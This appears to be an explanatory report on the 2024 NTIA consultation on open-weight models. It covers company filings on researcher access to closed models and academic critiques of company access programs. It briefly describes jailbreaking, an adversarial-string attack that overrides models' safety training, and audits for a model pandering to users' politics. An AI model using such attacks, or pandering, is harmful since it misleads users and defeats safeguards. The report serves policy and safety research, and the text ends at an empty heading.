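# What AI companies told the NTIA in 2024 about research access to closed models

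## The NTIA consultation and the kinds of access a researcher can have

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In February and March 2024 it held a public consultation on open-weight AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input, and a model is open-weight if the public can download them. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the respondents. Many of the best-known models of the time, including the one behind ChatGPT, were closed, meaning that the developer kept the weights and outsiders could reach the model only through the developer's own service, if at all. What a researcher can learn about a closed model depends on how much access the developer allows, and NTIA asked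 about that access only indirectly.

### Why NTIA asked, and what

President Biden ordered the consultation in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Under section 4.6, the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult industry, academia and civil society and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, can be used in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

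Section 4.6 lists three subjects for the consultation. The first is the risk that people will fine-tune models with open weights (train them further on data they choose) or remove their safeguards. The second is the benefit of open weights to innovation and research, including AI safety research. The third is the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage both the risks and the benefits. Research was therefore part of the mandate from the start, but only as a benefit of open weights.

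NTIA (2024) announced the consultation on 21 February 2024, writing that open weights may speed up safety research but may also make harms larger and more likely. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, with a deadline of 27 March. On 5 April NTIA (2024) reported 332 written comments, and NTIA's *open model weights report* followed in July. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the consultation (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

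NTIA asked nine numbered questions, and questions 3, 4 and 5 relate most directly to research. Question 3 was about the benefits of open weights compared with fully closed models. NTIA asked how open models can "enable or enhance scientific research", how open weights could improve safety, and whether the benefits change when the training data or source code is also available. In question 4, it asked about any other components that would change the risks or benefits if released with the weights. Question 5 covered technical issues, and in part 5f NTIA asked which components of a model need to be available, "and to whom", for anyone to analyze, evaluate, certify or red-team it (attack it to find its faults).

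None of the nine questions was about the terms on which companies let researchers use closed models. In part 1d, NTIA asked about access through a company's servers, but as one way to access an open model. In part 7j, it asked whether particular people should or should not have access to open-weight models. Part 5f comes closest because its wording covers any foundation model, and question 9 invited comment on anything NTIA had missed. A company with a research-access program, which gives approved researchers credits, early access or extra functions, could have described it under either. It had no duty to do so, and NTIA told commenters that they could skip questions, so the omission of such a program from a filing is weak evidence about the program.

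### Six kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe access in terms drawn from software testing. A user with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including the weights, the activations (intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would affect a chosen measure of error). Grey-box access falls between the two. They also include "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results. Within this scheme, a researcher may encounter six arrangements, ordered here roughly from the least the developer gives up to the most.

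The first kind of access is plain use of an API, an interface that lets outside users send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive outputs. This is enough to run a benchmark. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if a number is prime, on which performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. An API is also enough for what they call an existence proof, where one success by a closed system shows that some system can do a task. It is not enough for most studies of how confident a model is in, say, a medical diagnosis, because the usual methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. Asking the model to state its confidence does not solve this problem, because the figure it gives may be unrelated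 to those probabilities.

Some APIs also return output probabilities, which makes the access grey-box. This makes it possible to study diagnostic confidence and to run attacks that use the probabilities to guide the search for inputs that make a model fail. Developers have a reason to withhold the probabilities because, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out, outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Probabilities don't help a researcher who wants to know how further training changes a model's behavior. One such researcher, interviewed for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), said that without a practical way to fine-tune "I basically won't be able to do the project".

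Fine-tuning through an API would meet that need. The user uploads examples, the developer's servers train a version of the model on them, and the user can then query the result. An evaluator can use the same method to look for harmful abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but a customer who does it through a commercial API never sees the weights or activations, so in practice this access also falls between black-box and white-box. It doesn't allow experiments such as path patching, in which the researcher records the activations of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) while the model reads one input, pastes them in while it reads a different input, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that head plays some part in producing the answer. OpenAI is closing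 its fine-tuning service. An email from the company, which a customer quotes in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, gives existing customers until 6 January 2027 to run training jobs.

A developer can also give the weights to researchers it has vetted, which lets them do path patching. Casper and colleagues describe a more cautious version, "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders may run any computation they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is a generous form of structured access, Shevlane's term in *Structured access* (2022) for controlled use of a model under the developer's terms. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions two models with structured access programs for researchers in academia, government and civil society. With vetted access, anyone the developer has not admitted, including a skeptic, cannot rerun the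 patching experiment to check the results independently. The developer also has to guess whose work will matter, and *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing people by priority fields may shut out contributions nobody foresaw.

Researchers with enough computing power face no such gate when a model's weights are downloadable. Anyone can run the patching experiment, and anyone else can repeat it on an identical copy. Bucknall and Trager's survey of 66 safety papers gives some idea of how much research depends on this. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organization, nine used open-source models and two used a mixture. None relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 papers on evaluation did. The sample began with the publications of five AI organizations and added papers that cited them, so it probably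 overstates the share of in-house work, but the contrast between the two fields is to be expected given their methods.

Weights alone do not show where a behavior came from. Another of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees studied how models generalize from human feedback training. Without the training data, this researcher could not tell whether a model had learned a worrying behavior directly from the data or had generalized to it.

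Weights released together with the training data and code would let a researcher settle that. The researcher could also check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than ability. But even full release covers only the models released. Seven of the twelve researchers in the interviews brought up abilities that appear in larger models and are absent from smaller ones. If only closed models have a given ability, outsiders can't examine how it works inside the model, however open other models are.

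### Repeating a study and reproducing a model

People who call AI research "reproducible" may mean that a second team can repeat a study on the same model and compare results, or that a second team can train the model again from the same data and code. In the background to its questions, NTIA described open science as including the sharing of "the data and code required to reproduce results". A model's downloadable weights include neither its training data nor its training code.

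Suppose that in 2024 a hospital team put 500 examination questions to gpt-4-0613, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the model got 80% right. A second team can check that figure through the API if it has the questions, the exact prompts, the settings and the version label, and if OpenAI still serves that version. In a *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum, OpenAI set the shutdown of gpt-4-0613 for 23 October 2026. Once a version is shut down, it no longer accepts requests through the standard API, so an outsider can't confirm or refute the 80% by running the test again.

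This happens often. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. GPT-4 was the most common. About 78% of the mentions were of commercial closed models, and 42% were of a model that its vendor had already retired when the paper came out or would retire within two years. The true share is probably higher. GPT-4o, the second most common model, had no retirement date when the team did its count, so none of its mentions went into the 42%. (The team used GPT-4o itself to pull the model names out of the abstracts.)

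The interval can be much shorter than two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) finished its measurements on 11 June 2026, and when the same provider was checked again on 17 August, it no longer offered ten of the fifteen models named in the study. The audit covers only one provider, and a model with open weights might still be running elsewhere. GPT-4, whose weights are closed, stays available only if OpenAI or a partner keeps hosting it.

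An attempt to repeat a study can also fail while the model is still available. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) traces a jump in one model's prediction error, of nearly half a unit in a single day, to a change that OpenAI made to its API in November 2024. Hidden instructions and output filters can also cause trouble, since the developer can change them without changing the model. Developers can fix all of these problems without releasing any weights. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers let users pick an exact version, keep old versions running for a reasonable period, and give assurances that they have done so. They knew of no provider that did all of this. Bucknall and Trager had recommended stable versions three years earlier.

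Suppose the second team wants to know how GPT-4 reached its answers, including which activations carry the information that decides between two diagnoses. The API does not expose activations, so they need white-box access even if they can reproduce the score exactly. If OpenAI does not grant it, they can run the experiment on an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3. They will get a sound answer about Llama 3, but they will have no way to test whether it also holds for GPT-4.

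A third team suspects that the examination questions were in the training data. The direct test is to retrain the model without them and see whether the score drops, which requires the original data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. Switching to Llama 3 does not help this time, because the downloaded weights come with neither the data nor the training code. For this reason, Michaelov and colleagues consider open weights sufficient only "sometimes" for research into a model's mechanisms, but accept them without reservation for measuring and comparing what models do.

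## What the five companies told NTIA in March 2024

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta told NTIA that open weights help research. None described a standing program that lets outside researchers study its closed models more closely than an ordinary customer can. Meta came closest, with a few lines about Audiobox, an audio-generation model it had shared with a small group of researchers. It is unclear whether Anthropic filed.

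OpenAI and Meta host their own comments. The news sites The Decoder and MediaNama have copies of the Google and Microsoft comments, which match the passages that appear in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's report after the consultation.

### OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) based its argument on its own release history. In 2019 it was unsure whether people would use its new model GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, for purposes such as phishing. It staged the release, starting with a small version, so that outsiders could examine each version and discuss its effects before the next, larger one came out. When it saw no significant misuse, it released the full weights.

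OpenAI instead offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and the company could adjust access in response to misuse, which it could not do once people had downloaded the model. At the time, it talked about broadening access gradually. It did not tell NTIA whether that would ever include access to the weights.

OpenAI made one clear concession to open models in its comment. It listed "facilitating academic research on the internals of AI models" first among the benefits it had seen from open weights, ahead of running models on one's own devices and adapting them creatively. It pointed to two models whose weights it had released, CLIP (which matches images with text) and Whisper (which transcribes speech). It did not suggest how academics could study the internals of GPT-4.

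OpenAI's main evidence for keeping its flagship models behind an API was that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI couldn't have seen them. This is a good argument against letting everyone download the weights, but a much weaker one against giving a few vetted laboratories access to them. The attackers would still have had to use the API unless a laboratory leaked its copy, and a laboratory that ran its experiments on OpenAI's servers would have no copy to leak. OpenAI did not discuss sharing weights with vetted laboratories or hosting their experiments.

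OpenAI wrote about risk research mostly as work for developers. It said anyone building a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more should test it for catastrophic risks before release, whether through an API or as open weights. It added that tests for an open release should include fine-tuning the model as an attacker might. OpenAI described its own procedure, the Preparedness Framework, under which it rates models from "Low" to "Critical" risk, and asked governments to convene experts and build better tests. It suggested early access for only one group of outsiders, operators of critical infrastructure, who could use new models to strengthen their cyber-defenses, and it cited related projects funded by its Cybersecurity Grant Program. It did not mention its Researcher Access Program or any other scheme for academics, but NTIA had not asked about one.

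### Google

Google had both kinds of model to defend, the closed Gemini and the open-weight Gemma. In Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), openness is a matter of degree, with five levels:

- **Fully closed:** only the developer can use the model. Google's example was its own Gopher.
- **API access:** this may include extra functions such as fine-tuning. The example was Gemini Ultra 1.0, sold through Google's cloud service.
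- **Restricted weights:** the developer gives the weights to vetted researchers or developers under a license. The example was the first release of Meta's OPT language models.
- **Full weights:** anyone can download the weights, but the developer withholds some or all of the code. Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 fall here.
- **Fully open:** the developer also releases the code and sometimes the training data, as the research group EleutherAI did with GPT-J.

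Google cited a competitor's model as an example of restricted weights, the level of access most useful to an academic who studies closed models. It described only the API for Gemini.

Google endorsed structured access, citing Toby Shevlane's work. In Google's account of his argument, a developer can let people use a model's capabilities without giving them its weights. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can allow access to safe capabilities and block others. It can also tighten the controls if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, whereas it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Users get an "arm's-length" interaction with a model that would otherwise be unavailable to them.

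This suits researchers who want to measure what a model does, but not those who want to do path patching. Safety researchers also face a difficulty, because they often want to elicit the behavior that the developer blocks. Google did not say who should decide when such research counts as safe use, or whether approved researchers should get exemptions.

NTIA and Google used the term "structured access" differently. NTIA also cited Shevlane, but its example of structured access was giving weights to vetted researchers and not to the public. Google classified that as restricted weights and wrote that structured access keeps weights from becoming widely accessible. Google's endorsement of structured access is therefore not evidence that it favored sharing Gemini's weights with universities.

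Other commenters disagreed about how well structured access could substitute for open weights. RAND, a research organization, told NTIA that structured access could deliver many of the benefits of open weights with fewer of the risks. IBM argued that evaluators would be severely limited without "deep access", which includes the weights. Both can be right, since RAND was writing about users in general and IBM about people looking for faults.

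Google gave examples of the research value of open models. Researchers had found a way to reduce gender bias in the embeddings of BERT, an open Google model (embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text). Others had studied how to interpret a model's internal representations. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* used the gradients of open models to search for strings of text that override a model's safety training. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, so access to open weights had helped expose a weakness in closed models too. Meta cited the same paper as evidence that safeguards on an API can fail.

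Google nevertheless wanted the most capable models to be released more slowly. It suggested guidelines under which a developer would first serve such a model through an API or similar channel "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents", but did not specify how long. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, and Google proposed no extra functions for them in the meantime. For future models with dangerous capabilities, such as speeding up the development of hacking tools, Google favored a presumption against releasing the weights. Outsiders could then study those models' internals only by arrangement with the developer, which makes the missing detail about structured access more important.

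Google also asked for public funding for independent research by organizations able to carry out rigorous assessments, and for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that supplies researchers with computing power, data and models. It said it was contributing resources to the NAIRR pilot, but did not specify what they included, and it proposed a larger international equivalent. These measures would help researchers who cannot afford to run large open models, but would help with research on Gemini only if Google supplied access to it. Google named no research-access program for Gemini.

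### Microsoft

Microsoft (2024) argued for openness partly on the grounds that when researchers release their code, models and data, others can review and reproduce the results, then build on them. It added that it shares nearly all the research it produces, but did not distinguish between sharing a paper and sharing the model behind it.

Microsoft's submission includes a table that matches goals with the parts of a model needed to reach them. For "benchmark verification", Microsoft listed the weights, the code that runs the model on the tests, the benchmark data, and the evaluation metrics and results. For an evaluation with WMDP, it listed the weights and the code to run the model. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A footnote adds that the evaluator can run WMDP without the weights if the model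 is hosted or available through an API.

It is odd that the footnote covers WMDP and not benchmarks in general, since an API is enough to run many others. One possible explanation, which Microsoft did not give, is that verifying a result takes more than measuring it, because a provider can change the model behind its API. Microsoft presented the table as an illustration for developers planning an open release, so quoting it as a claim that closed models cannot be benchmarked would misrepresent it.

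In another table, Microsoft listed the risks of each way of distributing a model. Customers of a hosted model cannot modify or retrain it unless the provider allows this, and they rely on the provider to keep it available. Microsoft was writing about customers in general, but scientists who want to repeat a study depend on providers in the same way.

Microsoft proposed publicly funded "trusted environments" where outside evaluators could run tests and report the results. It named two possible hosts: the AI Safety Institute Consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the body that would operate NAIRR. Such an environment could in principle give researchers deep access to a closed model without giving them a copy. But that would depend on what developers put into it, and researchers might get only a well-equipped place to query an API. Microsoft did not commit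 to supplying closed models or propose a rule for choosing the researchers.

Microsoft also warned that future export controls could restrict international research on some models that anyone can download. US export rules exempt "published" technology, meaning technology available to the public without limits on distribution. A model whose license forbids certain uses might not qualify. Microsoft asked NTIA to align its definitions with the export rules. Like OpenAI and Google, it named no research-access program for closed models.

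### Meta

Meta's 48-page comment is the longest of the four and makes the strongest claims for openness. Meta told NTIA that closed models "must rely on in-house experts" to find and fix faults, so vulnerabilities may go unnoticed for long periods. Meta argued that if somebody stole such a model, only its developer would know enough to limit the damage, because nobody else would have been able to examine it.

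Meta's claim about in-house experts is wrong if taken literally, as its own examples show. Meta described an event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention where more than 2,500 people tested models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also cited academic work that found vulnerabilities in both closed and open models. Outsiders can find flaws in a closed model through its ordinary interface. Meta's claim does hold for tracing a flaw to its cause inside the model and for testing a repair that changes the weights, because outsiders can't do either without more access.

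Meta made this distinction when it answered part 5f, NTIA's question about which components an evaluator needs. It wrote that adversarial testing may require no more access than a typical user has, and that documentation may be enough to verify that a model meets certain requirements. Meta said that access to the weights allows deeper and more reliable analysis, and that testers simulating a hostile state should also have them, since a real state is more likely to obtain them. For a large group of testers who represent typical users, Meta recommended a simple interface, because learning to work with weights would waste their time.

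Several of Meta's examples show what researchers had done with its models. Testers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2, an early chatbot, into remembering misinformation, and Meta used the findings to make BlenderBot 3 more resistant. Researchers at the University of Maryland used OPT in work on watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's text so that a detector can recognize the text later. Meta called OPT open source, but Google cited its first release as an example of weights restricted to vetted outsiders. OPT is therefore a poor example for showing that research needs unrestricted release.

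Meta did not always release weights to everyone. It wrote that giving researchers access first may be appropriate for some highly advanced models, to allow time to understand and reduce the risks. It had done this with Llama and with DINO, a computer-vision model, before moving to more permissive licenses. With Audiobox, it published only a demonstration and a paper, on the grounds that people could use such tools to impersonate someone's voice. It gave the model itself to a small group of researchers, under what it called a special program, to study its applications and possible safeguards.

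Audiobox is the only case in the four filings of a company naming a model that it was withholding from the public and a program through which researchers could get it. Meta did not state how many researchers took part, how it chose them, or whether they could publish without its approval. (It also described its Llama Impact Grants, which had drawn more than 800 applicants, but these support socially useful applications of Llama 2, a model that anyone could already download under its license.)

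Meta's comments on safety and governance show the limits of its openness. More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, red-teamed Llama 2 before its release, but this was not the kind of public scrutiny that Meta praised elsewhere. Meta wrote that only staff who need a frontier model's weights for their jobs can have them until it finishes assessing the model. Meta thought it too early for governments to require particular safety measurements, and preferred to wait for common standards from NIST and others. It also reserved the right to keep a model closed for business reasons, citing estimates that training a single model would soon cost more than $1 billion.

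Meta was firmest about training data. When it releases model weights under permissive commercial licenses, it does not release the training datasets, and it warned that forcing developers to give third parties access to such data would "exponentially increase risk" to privacy. The risk is real because training data can contain personal information. But Meta's position also prevents outsiders from checking directly whether Llama 2's training data contains test questions, and Meta did not consider supervised access for this. It also asked the US government to protect American companies from foreign rules requiring them to give governments access to their models.

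### Anthropic

No comment by Anthropic on open weights has been found. Endnotes 24 to 286 of NTIA's report cite comments by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and many smaller organizations, but they cite Anthropic only for work it had published elsewhere, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic may still have commented, since NTIA did not have to cite all 332 comments. The complete list in docket NTIA-2023-0009 would show whether it did.

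NTIA held a separate consultation on AI accountability in 2023. Anything Anthropic submitted to it would be evidence of the company's views on accountability and should not be cited as a response to the questions on open weights.

### The filings compared

| Company | What open weights do for research | What it offered or proposed for researchers without the weights | Research-access program named | Left unaddressed |
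|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help academics study model internals | API and consumer products | None | How outsiders could study the internals of GPT-4 |
| Google | Support work on bias, interpretability and attacks | API, structured access in principle, funding for NAIRR | None | What structured access to Gemini would include |
| Microsoft | Let others review, reproduce and extend results | Hosted models, publicly funded "trusted environments" | None | Whether developers would place closed models in those environments |
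| Meta | Widen scrutiny and allow deeper analysis | Early release of some models to researchers | A "special program" for Audiobox | How it selected researchers, and on what terms |
| Anthropic | No filing found | No filing found | No filing found | Whether it filed |

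## The academic case that company access is narrow and discretionary

On Monday, 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex, a closed model that wrote computer code, that Thursday. Researchers had no copy of the model to keep using. On Wednesday, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, protested in a post on the blog AI Snake Oil, *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They searched the abstracts of computer science preprints written after August 2021 and found 96 that mentioned Codex. This is only a rough guide to how many papers relied on the model, since an abstract can mention it in passing and a paper can use it without naming it in the abstract. Kapoor and Narayanan thought 96 was probably an undercount, but their statement that "hundreds" of papers would become irreproducible goes beyond what they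 counted.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI recommended Codex users switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that it was worse than Codex in some settings, but even a better model would not have helped someone trying to check a published result. If the new model gave a different answer, the researcher could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differed.

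After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could keep using Codex if they filled out a form and the company approved them. It did not make clear who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or how many it would approve, and it offered the access only "for a limited period of time".

Academic critics raise four objections to access on these terms: the company can withdraw it, few people get it, it is too shallow for much research, and the company decides who studies what. Each objection needs its own evidence, because a program can have one of these faults without having the others. A company might let thousands of researchers query a model but let none of them examine its internals, or it might give the weights to just three laboratories with close ties to the company.

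### Access can be withdrawn

OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex shows that a company can end everyone's access to a model at once. OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models at the time, but Kapoor and Narayanan noted that it maintained them for only three months, less time than many papers take to get through peer review.

A company can also withdraw access from one researcher by suspending an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (a chatbot developer) and Midjourney (which sells an image generator) suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common the suspensions were or whether any were justified. It openly describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23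 authors, who helped show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund, and starting again soon cost hundreds of dollars.

Developers can reply that the power to withdraw access is the main safety advantage of an API. In its July 2024 report, NTIA accepted that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024) made the same point, but added that developers of closed models still had many problems to solve before their monitoring worked well in practice. The reply is strong when a model turns out to be dangerous, but it does little to defend the three days' notice OpenAI gave for Codex, which it was replacing with a newer model.

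Codex users needed only to rerun their experiments on the same model, and downloadable weights would have let them do so indefinitely. This answers another objection, that open weights alone don't let anyone retrain a model either.

The charge is easy to test by checking how much notice a company gives, how long it keeps old versions running, and whether a suspended researcher can appeal.

### Few people are admitted

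The evidence for this charge is weaker. Longpre and colleagues based it mainly on informal discussions among themselves and with peers who test AI systems. They reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs, and wrote that applicants without connections might never hear back. They suggested that companies may have assigned few staff to a long queue of applications, which would produce the same result without any intent to exclude critics. They acknowledged that their sample was skewed because it left out people who had been too worried about legal trouble to start such research. The charge is plausible, but they gave no figures for applications or approvals.

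Bucknall and Trager provide firmer evidence about researchers outside the companies. In their survey of 66 safety papers, company researchers wrote 37, and 26 of those used only models built in-house. Of the 18 papers academics wrote, one used an in-house model, ten used open-source models, five used an API and two used a mixture. Seven of their twelve interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said that a lack of access often decided whether a project went ahead. One said their laboratory had "just settled on other projects". These findings show that academics worked with less access than company staff, but not how many had applied for more and been refused.

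A company can answer that researchers don't have to go through its research program. Anyone with an account can use a public API, and much research needs nothing more. One interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that there was "still lots of low-hanging fruit" in studying inputs and outputs alone. However, a doctoral student working on evaluations said that experiments became expensive without free credits from OpenAI, especially when they had to be large enough for statistically significant results. Bucknall and Trager noted that OpenAI's Researcher Access Program subsidized such work, but suspected that the subsidy might be too small.

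Companies could settle the matter by publishing the number of applicants, the number they accept and where the successful ones work.

### The access is shallow

Casper and colleagues make the most detailed case that access to a model's outputs is not enough. Their paper is about audits, which are structured checks for risks, more than research in general. They ran no new experiment but sorted existing techniques by the access each one needs, and most need more than black-box access.

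Their central argument is that black-box tests can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none, because a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. Even if the answers match, the model may still pander in response to some prompt the auditor didn't think of.

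With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier, a small program that predicts from the model's activations which political side the user is on. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, which is better evidence that it won't pander to the user. This isn't proof, because the classifier may have missed information that was there, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

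Shallow access also makes it hard for researchers to know what they are testing. When a chatbot refuses a request, the model itself may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked the request or cut off the answer. Eight of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that companies provided too little information about their models. Bucknall and Trager cite a published explanation of one model's behavior that assumed the developer had trained the model on human feedback. Credible sources later told its author that this assumption was wrong, so the explanation no longer applied.

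Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had used only black-box access and limited documentation. They expected developers to keep access limited unless the law required more.

There are good replies to this charge. Evaluation research mostly studies behavior, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the results of black-box audits are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. But it also calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. In 2023, interpretability researchers told Bucknall and Trager that most of their field still worked on small models because its methods were not mature enough for the largest ones. So access to GPT-4's activations would have helped few of them at the time.

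The risk of a leak is a harder problem, since a stolen copy of the weights is as difficult to recall as a released one. Casper and colleagues proposed three safeguards:

- **Technical:** outsiders develop their tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer then runs the tests on the real one.
- **Physical:** outsiders work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.
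- **Legal:** contracts impose confidentiality, as they do in financial auditing.

None of these is a complete solution. Some internal data would let an outsider reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues say that designing an API that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* addresses the same problem with a matrix that relates types of access to their security risks. Bucknall and Trager also warned that confidentiality may keep researchers who receive sensitive information from publishing everything they learn from it. This restriction is harder for scientists, whose readers need to check their results, than for auditors.

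One can test this charge by comparing what a program's members and ordinary paying customers can do. If the only difference is free credits, the program makes access cheaper but doesn't let researchers do anything with the model that customers can't.

### The company chooses who studies what

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed the systems' flaws, including jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards). Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Some companies already offered a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a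 model in good faith and follow stated rules. But these promises mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access, and Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

The policies are better evidence than the informal discussions because anyone could check them. They show what companies were entitled to do, which was more than they usually did. Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but argued that the uncertainty still did harm, since researchers might pick milder topics or share their findings only with close contacts.

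"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two commitments. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers for unauthorized computer access or for getting around technical protections on copyrighted material. Researchers would have to follow rules such as reporting flaws promptly and respecting privacy. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would offer appeals and an independent review of research proposals. Protection would depend on how researchers behaved, so they would not need the company's approval in advance. The safe harbors would not cover criminal liability, and by themselves they would not give researchers deeper access to a model, such as to its activations.

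Companies have a serious objection to this. They can watch for misuse on an API, as OpenAI told NTIA it had done with state-backed hackers, but a researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon may look just like a criminal doing the same. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that universities, nonprofits or NAIRR vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The company could trace misuse through each organization's API keys. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for Meta's social media data. The proposal only partly resolves the objection, and Longpre and colleagues conceded that a company could still choose a handful of partners and leave out its critics.

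Even supporters of structured access have been uneasy about this discretion. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* argues for controlled access but notes that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggests handing such decisions to a neutral third party. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated program. The need to monitor users justifies keeping logs and cutting off people who cause harm, but it is a poor reason to let a company veto research that might embarrass it.

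In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warned that broad readings of terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" could still deter people from looking for flaws.

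*Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for flaw disclosure programs with legal protection, and for a shared system to pass reports between companies, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. In a talk that April, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre said that researchers had no safe harbor for AI flaws outside traditional security. That was too sweeping, since OpenAI had extended its safe harbor the year before.

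Whether this criticism applies to a given program depends on who selects the researchers, whether the criteria are public, which topics are off limits and whether the company can block publication.

### What academics told NTIA

The academics who wrote to NTIA mostly discussed the benefits of open weights and said little about company programs. The main comment from Stanford and Princeton scholars, hosted by Stanford HAI (2024), does not mention research-access programs, although seven of its 21 signatories had co-written the safe harbor paper, published three weeks earlier. The paper is therefore the source to cite for these scholars' criticism of such programs.

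The signatories told NTIA that weights are essential for several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety. They cited the blog post on Codex to support their claim that broad access makes science more reproducible. They also wrote that weights alone are not enough for some safety research, which also needs training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

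They asked how much risk open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already pose. They had reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found persuasive evidence of added risk in only one, the creation of child sexual abuse material. Their own preliminary assessment also found a considerable added risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent. They thought the evidence for most other dangers was too thin to justify substantial new requirements.

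The AI Policy and Governance Working Group came closer to addressing closed models. It recommended that the government consider staged and structured access with a "policy bias towards openness". One example was letting outsiders fine-tune a proprietary model in a controlled setting. A group of civil society organizations and academics wrote more generally about openness in *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter to the Commerce Secretary. They said that open models support reproducible research and are often cheaper and easier to fine-tune, but did not claim that openness is always beneficial.

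### NTIA's report of July 2024

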